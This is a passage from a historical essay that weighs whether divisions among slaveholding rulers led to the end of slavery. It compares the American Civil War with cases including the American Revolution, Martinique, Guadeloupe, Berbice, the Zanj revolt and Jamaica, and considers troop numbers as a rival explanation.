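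Whites who owned no slaves already had grievances. Biel reports that in North Carolina in 1850, owners paid about $118,000 in tax on slaves worth $203 million and more than $190,000 on land worth $98 million. The tax rate on land was therefore over three times the rate on slaves. The campaign to tax land and slaves equally split the state's Democratic Party. In December 1860 a wealthy North Carolinian, Kenneth Rayner, told a judge that men without slaves were swearing not to lift a finger to protect rich men's property.

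Brown was trying to win support for secession, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. Rayner's remark is better evidence because he made it privately. Biel, writing in the American Communist Party's journal, looks for class conflict everywhere, but many of the article's quotations come from slaveholders. These quotations do not prove that a revolt of poor whites was near. The New York Review of Books noted that abolitionist attacks were also drawing slaveholders closer together. In Mississippi and South Carolina, nearly half of free families owned slaves, and many others hoped to.

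Most white southerners opposed immediate secession when they chose delegates to their state conventions in the winter of 1860–61, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Southern Unionism*. A. P. Aldrich, a South Carolina secessionist, had written in November that the leaders would have to act first and make the common people follow. For such men, secession was partly a way to prevent division among southern whites, but it brought on a war with the federal government that had helped them keep slavery.

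### War reaches the plantations

The quarrels of the 1850s had raised hopes among the enslaved but had given them no chance to act. During the presidential campaign of 1856, some believed that the Republican candidate, John C. Frémont, would come and free them by force. That winter newspapers reported plots in almost every slave state. Frightened whites probably invented or exaggerated many of them, and no rebels held a town or a county. An enslaved ironworker in Tennessee said he knew about a plot but would die before describing it. His captors gave him 750 lashes, which killed him. White southerners continued to patrol the roads while they argued about taxes and secession.

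At first, slavery seemed to be a military asset in the war. An Alabama newspaper calculated in 1861 that the Confederacy could put 600,000 white men into the field, more than a tenth of its white population, because the enslaved would go on growing food. The North would have to take its soldiers from its farms and workshops. But those white men had also guarded the enslaved. By the middle of the war, women, children and a few older men ran many plantations. Before the fighting began, Scipio, an enslaved man in South Carolina, had told a northern visitor that the South would have to fight with one hand and hold down its slaves with the other.

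The neutralisation was on a much larger scale than in Saint-Domingue, because the federal army did more than tie down the Confederate army. The slaveholders had relied on federal troops as their reserve, and now those troops kept them from guarding the plantations.

Union commanders did not initially aim to free enslaved people. Du Bois, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), describes generals who promised to respect slavery, turned fugitives away or let masters search their camps. On 24 May 1861 three enslaved men who had been building Confederate fortifications reached Fort Monroe, which had sent troops against Nat Turner. Its commander, General Benjamin Butler, needed labourers and saw no reason to return the men to the enemy. He called them "contraband of war" and put them to work. Eight more people came two days later and 47 the day after that, and by the end of July there were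 900.

Washington approved Butler's decision within days. On 6 August Congress passed the First Confiscation Act, which ended masters' claims to any slaves they had used to support the rebellion. In early 1862 Congress made it a crime for soldiers to help return fugitives. On 1 January 1863 Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared that all enslaved people in the areas still in rebellion were free and opened the army to Black men. He did not free anyone in the slave states that had stayed in the Union, because he did not want to drive their slaveholders into the Confederacy.

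The Proclamation sought the help of the enslaved, as Sonthonax's offer had in 1793. Lincoln was in a stronger position than Sonthonax, who was close to defeat, but Sonthonax was appealing to people who already had an army. Most of the people Lincoln appealed to had no weapons, and his promise meant little until the Union army reached them. He wrote that recruiting Black soldiers "works doubly, weakening the enemy and strengthening us". At the end of 1863 he reported that about 100,000 formerly enslaved people were in the Union's military service. By the end of the war, about 180,000 Black men had served in the army and nearly 20,000 in the navy.

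The Confederates could have countered by offering enslaved people freedom in return for military service, as the Spartans did with the helots. But the Confederate Congress did not authorise the recruitment of Black soldiers until March 1865, weeks before the war ended, and even then it did not promise them freedom. Having gone to war to protect slavery, the Confederates could not easily offer emancipation to save themselves, even when their army was collapsing.

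### The general strike

W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black historian and sociologist, called the flight from the plantations a general strike. In his account, enslaved workers waited until they could see that the Union would not send them back and that their masters might lose, then took their labour from the Confederacy to the Union. He thought that perhaps half a million people took part directly, and that this transfer of labour decided the war. Some Union officers planned a simultaneous rising in which the enslaved would burn bridges, tear up railways and hide in the swamps. Du Bois thought the plan came to nothing because running to the army was an easier and safer way to freedom.

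In *DuBois's "General Strike"*, Oakes accepts the core of this account, agreeing that the transfer of half a million workers was indispensable to Union victory, though he adds that the North had other advantages. But he objects to the claim that northern leaders stumbled into emancipation. The former president John Quincy Adams had argued in the 1830s that the government could free slaves under its war powers, and Republicans cited him during the secession crisis. Two weeks after the first shots, Orville Browning, a conservative Republican, wrote to Lincoln that the enslaved would inevitably flock to the army. Oakes also finds Du Bois inconsistent, because if enslaved people waited until the army was ready to receive them, their arrival cannot also have forced an unwilling government to change its policy.

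The two accounts are easier to reconcile if policy and flight affected each other in turn. The first fugitives reached Fort Monroe before any policy existed, and Butler's decision encouraged hundreds more to follow. Their numbers gave Congress a practical reason to do what many Republicans already wanted. Officers who disliked emancipation, many of them Democrats, went on returning fugitives for months, so enslaved people who fled risked being sent back.

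Most enslaved people did not leave the plantations during the Civil War. In *The American Blindspot*, Ignatiev (1993) asks whether the flight of the others was a general strike, since some 3.5 million people stayed. Du Bois knew this and estimated that ten were left behind for every one who escaped. Many of those who stayed had no Union army within reach. Oakes adds that Du Bois overlooked evidence of widespread disruption even on farms the army never entered. Counting fugitives therefore understates how much control the masters lost, though nobody can say by how much.

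*Slavery and Emancipation*, in the Claremont Review of Books, emphasizes white politics instead. It argues that Black resistance could not end slavery by itself because a highly democratic political system stood in the way and kept suppressing the issue, and that only the break-up of that system and a war could end slavery. The lack of successful revolts before 1861 and the white majority in most states support this view. Only an extraordinary revolt could have defeated the Southern militias backed by the federal army.

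But the people who ran away helped start the quarrel among white politicians over fugitives. Their escapes turned the constitutional clause into court cases, rescues and votes, each of which made northerners decide whether to help. Escapes could have this effect only because northern states had already abolished slavery. Abolition in the North made flight more promising, flight led slaveholders to demand more from the North, and those demands lost them northern support. An account in which the enslaved simply waited for whites to divide leaves out the effects of their flight, as well as the Black soldiers without whom Lincoln thought the Union could not have won.

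### Conflict inside the Confederacy

The Confederacy began conscription in April 1862. In October its Congress exempted one white man, either the owner or an overseer, on each plantation with at least twenty slaves. The law is unusually direct evidence of how many guards slavery needed. The Confederates were short of soldiers, yet they kept thousands of fit men at home because they did not trust the enslaved to keep working unsupervised. Poorer families, whose own men had gone into the army, saw the law as a way for the rich to avoid service.

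Essential Civil War Curriculum reports that planters grew too much cotton and tobacco and too little food, and that women rioted for bread from Richmond to Galveston. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, and by 1864 two thirds of the army was absent, with or without leave. Armed bands of deserters controlled large stretches of countryside. American Heritage argues that this unrest went beyond war-weariness and calls it the South's "inner civil war". In the mountains of western Virginia, Unionists broke away from the state and formed West Virginia, which joined the Union in 1863.

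West Virginians broke with their state's government from the start and sought federal help against it. Most of the desertion came later, and it was at least partly a result of defeats and shortages that the Union had caused. Hungry soldiers who left a losing army may not have cared about planters at all. But slavery itself also divided white southerners, because the twenty-slave exemption protected it by making the burdens of the war less equal.

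Freehling finds the more damaging division further north. His book *The South vs. the South* examines the four slave states that never joined the Confederacy: Maryland, Delaware, Kentucky and Missouri. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he thinks industry had made them more like the North. Far more of their white men joined the Union army or stayed at home than fought for the Confederacy. According to the publisher's description on the bookselling site Desertcart, 450,000 Union troops came from the South, and the border states held half the South's industrial capacity. By the usual estimates, about 200,000 of these troops were white men from the border states, 100,000 white men from the Confederate states and 150,000 Black southerners.

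Census figures show roughly how much the border states mattered. Free people on the Union side outnumbered those in the Confederacy by nearly four to one. If the 2.7 million free people of the four border states had all gone with the Confederacy, the ratio would have fallen to a little over two to one. A united South would still have been weaker, but it would have had a much better chance of wearing the North down until it offered terms.

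### Divided rulers or a defeated section

Whether the slaveholders lost because their ruling group divided depends on who belonged to it.

| Ruling group | What it did in the war | Bearing on the unity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Free whites of the whole United States | Fought a civil war against each other | Strong support: division came before collapse |
| Whites of the fifteen slave states | Eleven states seceded and four did not; about 300,000 men fought for the Union | Partial support |
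| Whites of the eleven Confederate states | Mostly held together for three years or more; about 100,000 men fought for the Union | Evidence that a fairly united group can lose to a stronger outsider |

In 1850 many northerners partly fit the definition of the ruling group. Merchants and mill-owners made money from slave-grown cotton, and federal law could summon any citizen to help catch a fugitive. But most northern farmers and workers had no part in ruling the enslaved, and their refusal to enforce the law shows that slaveholders could not count on them. Counting them as rulers because they were white, and then calling the war a split among rulers, would make the unity claim true by definition.

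The federal government is harder to classify than the northern public. Slaveholders had supplied many of its presidents and judges and had been protected by its army, so until 1860 it was reasonable to count the men who ran it as part of the ruling group. Lincoln's election put people hostile to slavery in charge, and secession turned the rest of the government against the planters. The ruling group therefore split while slavery was profitable, the militia was strong and no enslaved rebels were in the field. If federal leaders are counted this way, the American case is stronger evidence than Saint-Domingue for the claim that unity failed first, because in Saint-Domingue the enslaved had fought for almost two years before the decisive split.

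Inside the Confederacy, however, whites stayed united long enough to fight one of the largest wars of the century, and their unity did not save slavery. They had needed the cooperation, or at least the neutrality, of the North's much larger free population, which they could not control. Colonial planters depended on a distant government in a similar way, but southern slaveholders had come to regard the federal government as their own and were slower to see the danger of depending on it.

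Loyalty to the federal government did not save slavery either. Kentucky's slaveholders remained in the Union, and the Emancipation Proclamation did not free their slaves. But thousands of enslaved Kentuckians then gained their freedom by enlisting in the Union army, and in December 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment freed the rest without compensation to their owners.

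## Rulers who divided and kept their slaves, and united rulers who lost them

Eighty years before the Civil War, slavery in the American South survived a war that also divided slaveholders. Between 1775 and 1783, American patriots fought the British government and their loyalist neighbours, and there were slaveholders on both sides. Slavery in Virginia and South Carolina went on growing, which is evidence against the idea that a split among rulers usually frees the people beneath them. Slavery also outlasted civil wars in Martinique and Rome. Slaveholders in Berbice and Jamaica were not fighting each other, but they lost control of their slaves, for a year in Berbice and permanently in Jamaica.

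### The American Revolution

By November 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, had lost most of the colony and was living on a ship. He offered freedom to rebels' slaves and servants who could bear arms and joined him. Perhaps a thousand people or more reached him over the following months, and he formed the men into a regiment. Smallpox killed several hundred of them. When he gave up and left Virginia in the summer of 1776, he took only about 300.

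Dunmore owned slaves himself, and his offer did not extend to the slaves of loyalists. In 1779 the British commander, Sir Henry Clinton, promised protection to any rebel's slave who reached his lines, whether or not the slave would fight. Recent estimates put the number who fled to the British during the war at about 20,000, while older ones run as high as 100,000. But the British could not promise freedom to every slave without losing the support of loyalist planters. They also had hundreds of thousands of slaves in their own Caribbean colonies.

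The patriots of the Deep South refused to compete with the British for the support of slaves. In 1779 Congress recommended that South Carolina and Georgia arm 3,000 slaves, pay their owners and free the men at the end of the war. Both states rejected the plan, even though the British had already taken Savannah and were threatening Charleston. Charleston fell the next year, but the patriots still won the war, largely because France had entered it.

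The British mostly kept their word to the people who had reached them. George Washington wanted these people back, but Sir Guy Carleton, the last British commander in New York, refused, and about 3,000 of them sailed from there to Nova Scotia. This did little harm to slavery in the South because the freed people, including the most experienced of them, left for Canada and elsewhere, unlike the armed former slaves in the worked example. Departing loyalists also took thousands of still-enslaved people with them. The colonies had around half a million slaves when the war began, and the census of 1790 counted almost 700,000.

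The war did help end slavery in the North. Pennsylvania in 1780, and Connecticut and Rhode Island in 1784, passed laws that freed the children of enslaved mothers once they grew up. According to History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution*, these cautious measures "left plantation slavery quite unscathed". The laws later added to the dispute over fugitive slaves, but southern slavery lasted eighty years after this first split.

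### Martinique, Guadeloupe and Grenada

Martinique is a harder case for the unity claim, because about four fifths of its people were enslaved. Its planters and merchants quarrelled over debt. Merchants in the port of Saint-Pierre had lent the planters money to set up their estates and went on supplying them on credit. *La révolution aux Antilles* (Dermigny and Debien, 1955) describes planters who owed two or three times what their estates were worth and could sell their crop only to their creditor. The planters wanted to trade with foreigners, but the merchants opposed this because their hold on the crop was the best security they had.

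In November 1789 Saint-Pierre won 37 of the 121 seats in the colonial assembly. The planters' majority then prepared a new assembly in which the town would have 8 of 81 seats. Saint-Pierre broke away, formed its own government and armed a militia. Its merchants called themselves patriots and had the support of sailors, clerks and poorer whites. On 3 June 1790, after a religious procession, white patriots there killed 17 free people of colour according to Dermigny and Debien, or 13 according to Régent (2013) in *Guerres civiles et surenchère de la liberté*.

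The planters had already been seeking the support of the free people of colour, and the killings secured the alliance. Governor Damas marched on Saint-Pierre with 1,600 militiamen and 400 armed slaves, and the town surrendered within a week. The planters' assembly then had several hundred people arrested, including some of its members' biggest creditors. In September most of the garrison mutinied and joined the patriots, who now held both main towns. The planters withdrew to a fortified camp in the hills and repelled an attack on the 25th. Their forces included 900 slaves under a runaway known as Compère Fayence, who called himself a general.

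The presence of armed Black men in a war between whites encouraged others to leave the plantations, and Dermigny and Debien think this alarmed both sides equally. The war ended in March 1791, after troops had arrived from France. The planters disarmed the enslaved soldiers, freed their main leaders and sent the others back to their masters with a guarantee that they would be well received.

In August 1789, slaves in Martinique revolted in the belief that the king had freed them, according to a review of William Cormack's book *Patriots, Royalists, and Terrorists in the West Indies*. Within two years, the island had rival governments, a mutinous army and armed slaves, yet no general slave revolt followed the civil war.

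One possible reason is the planters' alliance with the free people of colour, who supplied them with trained militiamen in Martinique. In Saint-Domingue, whites drove the free people of colour into revolt. Régent adds that in Martinique they also commanded the slaves whom the planters recruited in the towns. That probably helped the planters to win and to get the weapons back afterwards.

Slavery also survived the end of the alliance. When France gave free men of colour equal rights in 1792, most of those in Martinique went over to the Republic, explaining that they had backed the planters only to obtain equality. The planters declared for the king, turned away a French convoy and lost the island early in 1793 to republicans who were also arming slaves. But the Republic still promised to preserve slavery. The alliance therefore better explains who won in 1791 than why slavery lasted. Both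 parties wanted it to last, because merchants had lent money against sugar that slaves would grow, and emancipation would have ruined them along with their debtors.

France abolished slavery on 4 February 1794. British troops began landing in Martinique the next day, after planters had asked Britain for protection. According to the review of Cormack, planters and occupiers quarrelled over trade, taxes and confiscated property but worked together to maintain slavery. Britain returned the island in 1802 to France, then under Napoleon, and slavery continued there until 1848.

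Neighbouring Guadeloupe had much the same quarrels. Régent writes that planters there also armed slaves against the patriots and won. The British captured the island in April 1794, but in June the French commissioner Victor Hugues landed with about 1,500 men and the decree of abolition. According to *Slaves and ‘Free Coloureds’ in the French Islands of the Caribbean*, slaves joined him in large numbers and by December had helped him drive the British out. *The French Revolutionary Script in Martinique and Guadeloupe, 1789-1802* (Kleiser, 2021) also dates the split between the two islands' histories to 1794. White disunity cannot explain the split, because both islands had plenty of it. The obvious difference is that a government committed to general freedom reached Guadeloupe but not Martinique. Yellow fever and thin British garrisons also helped Hugues.

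An offer of general freedom could still fail. In March 1795 Julien Fédon, a landowner of mixed descent in British Grenada, freed the 95 slaves on his own plantation and promised liberty to any others who joined his revolt. Thousands did, and for most of a year the British held little except the capital, St George's. They offered an amnesty and recruited slaves as Black Rangers. Some 5,000 fresh troops landed in March 1796, and by July the British had crushed the revolt. Fédon's offer was sincere and he had every reason to honour it, but Britain could send more soldiers than he could fight.

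### The Roman civil wars

Roman generals fought each other on and off for most of the first century BC, and slavery in Italy was as strong afterward as before. Rome is a weak test of minority rule, because slaves were probably well under half of Italy's population. It is better evidence of what factions did with the slaves they recruited.

In about 82 BC, the dictator Sulla freed more than 10,000 young slaves of his dead enemies and made them citizens. He kept his promise and gained loyal supporters in Rome. The arrangement did not include other slaves.

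Sextus Pompeius, a son of Caesar's rival Pompey, held Sicily from about 42 BC and welcomed runaway slaves into his fleet. In 39 BC his enemies, including Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, made a treaty with him that confirmed these men's freedom. Three years later Octavian defeated him and took over much of his army. According to the historian Appian, who wrote in the second century AD, Octavian then sent sealed letters to his commanders with orders to open them all on the same day. The commanders arrested the former slaves in their camps before anyone could warn them. Octavian returned them to their masters and executed those whom nobody claimed.

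In the *Res Gestae* (chapter 25), the record of his achievements that he left for public display, Augustus boasts that he handed back about 30,000 slaves who had fled from their masters and taken up arms against the state. He calls the war a war on pirates and does not mention the treaty. The figure is his own, but the episode shows how a faction could recruit thousands of slaves without weakening slavery. Once Sextus was gone, the slaves had no rival leader to turn to, and Octavian had more to gain from grateful slaveholders than from the slaves.

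From 73 to 71 BC, Spartacus led the largest slave revolt in Italy. It began while some of Rome's best troops were in Spain fighting Sertorius, a rebel Roman general, and others were at war in the east. These wars probably gave Spartacus time, but neither Roman side made him an offer, and he lost when the Senate gave Crassus enough legions.

### The Zanj revolt and the killings at Samarra

In the ninth century, landowners near Basra, in southern Iraq, used gangs of slaves to strip the salty crust from the soil and make it fit for farming. Many of the slaves came from East Africa, and Arabic writers called them the Zanj. Most of what is known about their revolt comes from al-Tabari, a chronicler living in Baghdad at the time.

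The Zanj revolt followed eight years of violence at Samarra, the capital of the Abbasid caliphs. The caliphs had come to depend on Turkish guards, whose officers fought each other over pay and who should rule. Four of the five caliphs who reigned between 861 and 870 died violently. In 865 and 866, two rival caliphs fought a war around Baghdad. The fourth of the five caliphs died in July 869, and the Zanj revolted that September.

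Their leader, Ali ibn Muhammad, was a free man who had spent time around the court at Samarra and had already tried to exploit a feud between two factions in Basra. He promised the labourers wealth and slaves of their own. They took one town after another and sacked Basra in 871. They could rise because the men who should have stopped them were occupied elsewhere. No party at Samarra had offered them anything, so this is a fairly pure case of neutralisation.

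In 870 a new caliph took the throne, and his brother al-Muwaffaq gradually brought the army under control. He could not concentrate on the Zanj at first because he also had to stop an invasion from eastern Iran, which he did in 876. From 879 he attacked them with his whole force, besieging their capital for more than two years. He also offered pardons and pay to deserters and displayed them in fine robes within sight of the walls. The city fell in 883 and Ali died.

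The timing supports the view that a split among rulers gives slaves a chance to revolt and that reuniting removes it. But the Zanj won some of their greatest victories after the killings at Samarra had stopped. The quarrels there explain the start of the revolt better than its fourteen-year length. The Iranian war and the canals and marshes that hindered cavalry matter more in explaining why it lasted. Al-Muwaffaq's pardons also show that a ruling group can try to win over rebels after it has reunited. Landowners do not seem to have used labour gangs on the same scale again, but slavery in the caliphate continued for many centuries.

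### Berbice in 1763

Berbice was a small Dutch colony on the coast of what is now Guyana. In early 1763 it had about 350 whites and more than 4,000 slaves, a ratio close to Saint-Domingue's. Disease had been killing its soldiers for years, and only a few dozen were fit to fight. Slaves on the Canje River rebelled in February, and within weeks the revolt had spread to most of the colony's plantations.

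The Dutch were frightened and divided. Governor van Hoogenheim wanted to hold Fort Nassau, while most of the colonists wanted to leave. They did not use force against each other, and in March they burned the fort and retreated down the river. In the terms of the worked example, the number of armed rulers (*N*) was already below the number needed as guards (*R*) before they disagreed.

The rebels, led by Coffij, held most of the colony for about ten months. He proposed that the Dutch keep the lower river and his people live free on the upper part. The governor dragged out the talks while he waited for help from other Dutch colonies and from Europe. Meanwhile the rebels quarrelled, and Coffij killed himself after losing power to a rival. Dutch troops and their Indigenous allies defeated the last rebels in 1764 and executed more than a hundred people.

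During the fighting, several dozen soldiers on the Dutch side mutinied and tried to join the rebels. The mutiny came months after the colony had nearly fallen, so it cannot have caused the revolt. Berbice is therefore a counterexample, at least for most of a year, to the strict claim that united rulers keep control of the people they enslave. The planters later regained control because the Dutch state supplied the soldiers they lacked.

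### Jamaica, Barbados and the British Parliament

In 1831 Jamaica had about 30,000 whites and ten times as many slaves, according to *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831*. The whites were united in defending slavery. Their opponents were in London, where a campaign for immediate abolition had begun in the House of Commons in April. The Colonial Office expected trouble and in June sent the governors a royal proclamation to calm the slaves. From July to November the planters held public meetings against abolition. Newspapers printed the speeches, some of which called for armed revolt against Britain or discussed help from the United States.

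Slaves could thus learn from their own masters that powerful people in London wanted to free them. They had also come to see the white missionaries on the island as allies, although the missionaries preached obedience. The rebels organised through networks of religious meetings that had grown up around the missions. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher, planned a refusal to work after Christmas, and on 27 December a fire on Kensington estate began a much larger rising. Estimates of the number who took part range from 18,000 to 60,000. Troops and militia broke the main revolt in about two weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people.

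Barbados had followed a similar course fifteen years earlier. *The Slave-Drivers' War* (Beckles, 1985) traces the planning of the 1816 revolt to the months after the island's assembly rejected a British bill to register slaves. Three literate free men of colour told enslaved people on the estates that the planters were blocking their freedom and that they would have to fight for it. Militia and imperial troops, including Black soldiers of the West India Regiment, defeated the rebels within three days. One white militiaman died in battle. The governor counted 144 executions, and an anonymous account put the rebel dead at nearly 1,000.

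On both islands the garrison still obeyed orders to put down the revolt. The planters lost Britain's backing later, in Parliament. Jamaican mobs destroyed mission chapels, and missionaries went home to campaign for abolition. Reform of the House of Commons in 1832 weakened the planters' allies there. In 1833 Parliament passed an act that freed about 800,000 people from 1834, though most had to keep working for their former masters as "apprentices" until 1838. Historians disagree about how much the revolt hastened the act, but it certainly made slavery look expensive to defend.

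The planters could hardly fight Britain while they relied on British troops to hold down their slaves. Parliament also made submission easier by giving owners £20 million in compensation.

Slavery ended without a war among the rulers, whether or not Parliament counts as part of the ruling group. If Parliament was an outside power, the rulers were united and still lost their slaves, so unity was not sufficient. If Parliament was part of the ruling group, the rulers were divided over slavery itself. Jamaican planters talked about armed revolt but did not raise an army, so the conflict falls just short of a split as defined here.

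### When an offer of freedom threatens slavery

| Case | Conflict among the rulers | How it weakened control | What happened to slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Revolution, 1775–1783 | Patriots fought loyalists and Britain | Neutralisation; Britain bid for rebels' slaves only | Survived and grew in the South |
| Martinique, 1789–1794 | Planters fought merchants; royalists later fought republicans | Neutralisation; mutiny; limited bidding | Survived until 1848 |
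| Guadeloupe, 1794 | Republicans fought royalists and Britain | France offered general freedom | Ended, until France restored it in 1802 |
| Grenada, 1795–1796 | A planter of colour led a revolt with French help | Both sides bid | Survived after Britain sent an army |
| Roman civil wars | Generals fought for power | Neutralisation; limited bidding | Survived |
| Zanj revolt, 869–883 | Officers killed caliphs and fought each other | Neutralisation, without a bid from any faction | Rebels held territory for fourteen years; slavery survived |
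| Berbice, 1763–1764 | None evident before the revolt | Too few soldiers | Rebels held most of the colony for ten months; slavery survived |
| Jamaica, 1831–1833 | Planters opposed Parliament, without fighting | Expectations rose; the outside guarantee failed | The revolt failed; Parliament ended slavery |

These cases contradict the necessity claim, that divided rulers always lose their slaves. They suggest that a split endangers slavery when one side makes promises to the enslaved to win their support and then has to keep them. The danger is much smaller when every faction wants slavery to continue, because each has a reason to offer little and to withdraw its offers once the fighting is over.

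As Régent argues, competition led factions in the French colonies to escalate their offers to slaves. They first promised freedom to their own trusted slaves, then recruited runaways, and finally incited their enemies' slaves to rise. But hesitating to offer more did not lead to defeat everywhere, as Régent also concludes it did. South Carolina's patriots refused to make any such offers and won with French help.

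Promises of freedom were also easy to break. In 1791 free people of colour near Port-au-Prince promised freedom to about 300 slaves, known as the "Swiss", and then made peace with the white planters. The two groups enrolled some of the men in the rural police and deported the rest, most of whom died. Like Octavian's sailors, these men had no other side to join after the peace, and their recruiters needed good relations with slaveholders more than they needed soldiers.

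A ruler who promised slaves freedom in return for fighting was more likely to keep his word if he had no slaves of his own, and more likely still if his recruits kept their weapons in large, separate units and the enemy was still in the field. All of this was true of the French commissioners in Saint-Domingue in 1793, who were competing with Spain for an existing army of rebel slaves, as the BnF's *Slave uprisings in french colonies* recounts. The Union government was less worried about losing its recruits, but it needed Black soldiers to finish the war, and its leading party disliked slavery. By 1802 France no longer needed the freed people of Guadeloupe, and Napoleon re-enslaved them.

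How widely rulers promise freedom also matters. Sulla kept his promise to 10,000 men and Britain kept its promise to several thousand, but neither did much damage to slavery because the freed men had little to do with those who remained enslaved. A promise to everyone in a province is much harder to limit.

The refined claim becomes circular if a historian decides that a faction "had to" keep its promise because it did keep it. The evidence has to come from before the outcome, such as who still had weapons, how many people the offer covered, and whether the bidder owned slaves. The claim also came from these cases, so they cannot be an independent test of it.

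The wars of independence in Spanish America are a partial example of divided rulers keeping their slaves. In Venezuela royalists and patriots both recruited slaves, and slaveholders fought on both sides. In 1816 Simón Bolívar offered freedom to slaves who would fight, in return for ships and guns from Haiti's president, Alexandre Pétion. Under the refined claim, we would expect soldiers to be freed and slavery to survive, which is roughly what happened. The new republic's congress declined to free all slaves, and in 1821 it freed only children born from then on, once they reached eighteen. Venezuela did not abolish slavery until 1854, but the wars had started its decline, which suggests that even a limited offer of freedom can gradually weaken slavery.

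### The splits that nobody counts

These cases don't show how likely a split among rulers is to free any slaves. To estimate that, a historian would need to count the splits that no revolt followed, and books about slavery seldom mention those.

A list of revolts cannot by itself show whether division among rulers causes revolt, because it leaves out how often rulers were divided when no revolt occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that historians have records of slave regimes for 400 decades in all, that a serious revolt broke out in 12 of them, and that the rulers were divided in 9 of those 12. If rulers were divided in only 100 of the 400 decades, revolts broke out in 9% of divided decades and 1% of the others, which is strong evidence that division causes revolt. If rulers were divided in 300 of the 400, revolts broke out in 3% of decades whether or not rulers were divided, so division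 made no difference. Even in the first case, 91 of the 100 divided decades passed without a serious revolt.

For the Americas between the 1770s and the 1840s, the records contain at least 180 slave revolts and conspiracies, some of which frightened whites may have imagined. There is no matching list of quarrels among slaveholders, but ancient Greece gives a rough idea of what one might show. Its cities had well over two hundred known outbreaks of civil strife before the death of Alexander in 323 BC. Yet *Large Scale Slave Revolts in Ancient Greece* (Vujčić 2023), which treats the helots as a separate matter, finds virtually no slave revolts in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, and only three reasonably certain ones in all of Greek history. The earliest of the three broke out in about 135 BC, in Attica and on Delos, after news arrived of a great slave revolt in Sicily. The sources mention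 no quarrel among the masters.

Slaves were a minority in most Greek cities, so these figures are weaker evidence about places like Saint-Domingue. Vujčić's definition also leaves out slaves who fought for one party in a civil war. On the island of Corcyra in 427 BC, both parties offered freedom to slaves in the countryside, and most of those who responded joined the democrats. Under that definition, a list of slave revolts would omit Corcyra, even though the refined claim is about cases like it.

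A fair count would start with splits among rulers, record what each side offered the enslaved, and compare what followed with what happened in years when the masters were at peace with each other. The records are a serious obstacle. If a chronicler of a civil war doesn't mention slaves, they may have stayed at work, or he may have thought them unimportant.

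## Troop numbers, war and the organisation of the enslaved as rival explanations

The masters of Saint-Domingue were fighting each other in 1793. The BnF, France's national library, attributes the abolition of slavery there that year to a military crisis, a commissioner with an abolitionist past and a huge slave insurrection that nobody had defeated. It does not list the masters' quarrels as a cause, though they had contributed to the crisis.

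When several conditions fail together, a historian can make a case for any of them as the cause of the collapse. The three main alternatives to disunity among the rulers are a shortage of soldiers, war with a foreign power, and the ability of the enslaved to organise and fight.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the unity claim does not |
|---|---|
| Troop numbers | United masters face revolt when soldiers leave, and divided masters stay safe while they have enough of them |
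| Foreign war | Revolts break out in several colonies at about the same time, however well the masters in each get on |
| Organisation | Among equally united masters, revolt comes where the enslaved have leaders, military experience and ground they can defend |

Large revolts were too rare for statistics to settle the matter. The BnF counts more than a hundred armed slave rebellions in the Americas, of which only about fifteen involved a thousand or more slaves. Nearly half of those took place in Saint-Domingue between 1791 and 1793, so a general theory of large slave revolts would rest largely on one colony over three years. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful.

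### Jamaica's garrison in the 1790s

Jamaica, a British sugar island near Saint-Domingue, had about ten slaves for every white person. In *Jamaica and the Saint Domingue Slave Revolt, 1791-1793*, Geggus (1981) asked why Jamaica stayed calm during the revolt. Its slaves were well informed about the revolution and welcomed it, and some on the crowded north coast apparently planned a rising for Christmas 1791, yet there was little open resistance. Planters kept buying captives, and Geggus cites a newspaper report that about 30,000 arrived between October 1792 and July 1793. On Genovese's list, a rising share of people born in Africa should have made revolt more likely.

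Geggus later concluded from evidence on several American slave societies that troop levels did much to deter revolt. Figures from the Spanish Caribbean also supported this. Jamaica was better garrisoned for its size than Saint-Domingue. The kind of soldier mattered too. Geggus defends the choice of cavalry for mountainous Jamaica because most people lived in the plains, where horsemen could move quickly. In Saint-Domingue the insurgents easily outran white infantrymen, who wore woollen jackets and carried twelve-pound muskets.

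Jamaica's whites were also fairly united in the 1790s, so the island's calm fits the unity claim equally well. To separate the effect of troops from that of unity, we need periods when the soldiers left and the masters stayed united.

In 1776, as a regiment was leaving Jamaica for the war in North America, whites in Hanover, a parish at the western end of the island, uncovered a plot among their slaves. Some of the slaves said under questioning that they had chosen the moment because the troops were going. Confessions made under threat of death are poor evidence, but the timing fits their account, and no quarrel among the planters explains it.

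The troop explanation fits events in the 1790s less well. In September 1793 Britain took the first soldiers it sent to Saint-Domingue from the garrison in Jamaica, where no general revolt followed. In July 1795 the maroons of Trelawny Town, descendants of runaways who lived under a treaty with the British, did revolt. The governor had to recall a regiment that had just sailed for Saint-Domingue, and he eventually used about 5,000 soldiers and militiamen against 200 or 300 maroons. Most plantation slaves did not join them. They had little reason to trust the maroons, who had promised in their treaty to hand over runaways. A weak garrison made revolt more likely, but people still needed a reason to think others would join them.

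A count of regular soldiers also leaves out much of the force that planters could use. Graham's *A Descent into Hellshire* studies an 1819 campaign against runaways in Jamaica's Hellshire Hills, in which the planters relied mainly on their own resources and on the help of free and enslaved people of colour, especially three parties of maroons. A garrison of 2,000 men was therefore much stronger with the maroons on its side than with them against it.

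### Why garrisons shrank

Troop numbers may explain when slaves revolted, but they depended on other things, including disease and how united the rulers were. Disease had reduced the garrison of Berbice to a few dozen fit men. At Port-au-Prince in March 1791, the soldiers stayed in the colony but the governor lost control of them in a mutiny, which was part of a quarrel among the rulers. Unity can also enlarge a garrison. Jamaica's assembly regularly voted money to support the British troops on the island, which would have been hard if the planters had been at war with each other.

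If a quarrel among the masters weakens a garrison and a revolt follows, the quarrel contributed to the revolt by reducing the number of soldiers, so the troop explanation is part of the unity explanation. The two are rivals when soldiers are drawn away for a reason unrelated to the masters' relations, such as a foreign war. A historian who compared only colonies with equal garrisons would underestimate the importance of unity, because the comparison would exclude any harm that quarrels did by weakening garrisons.

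### Foreign war and the revolt in Grenada

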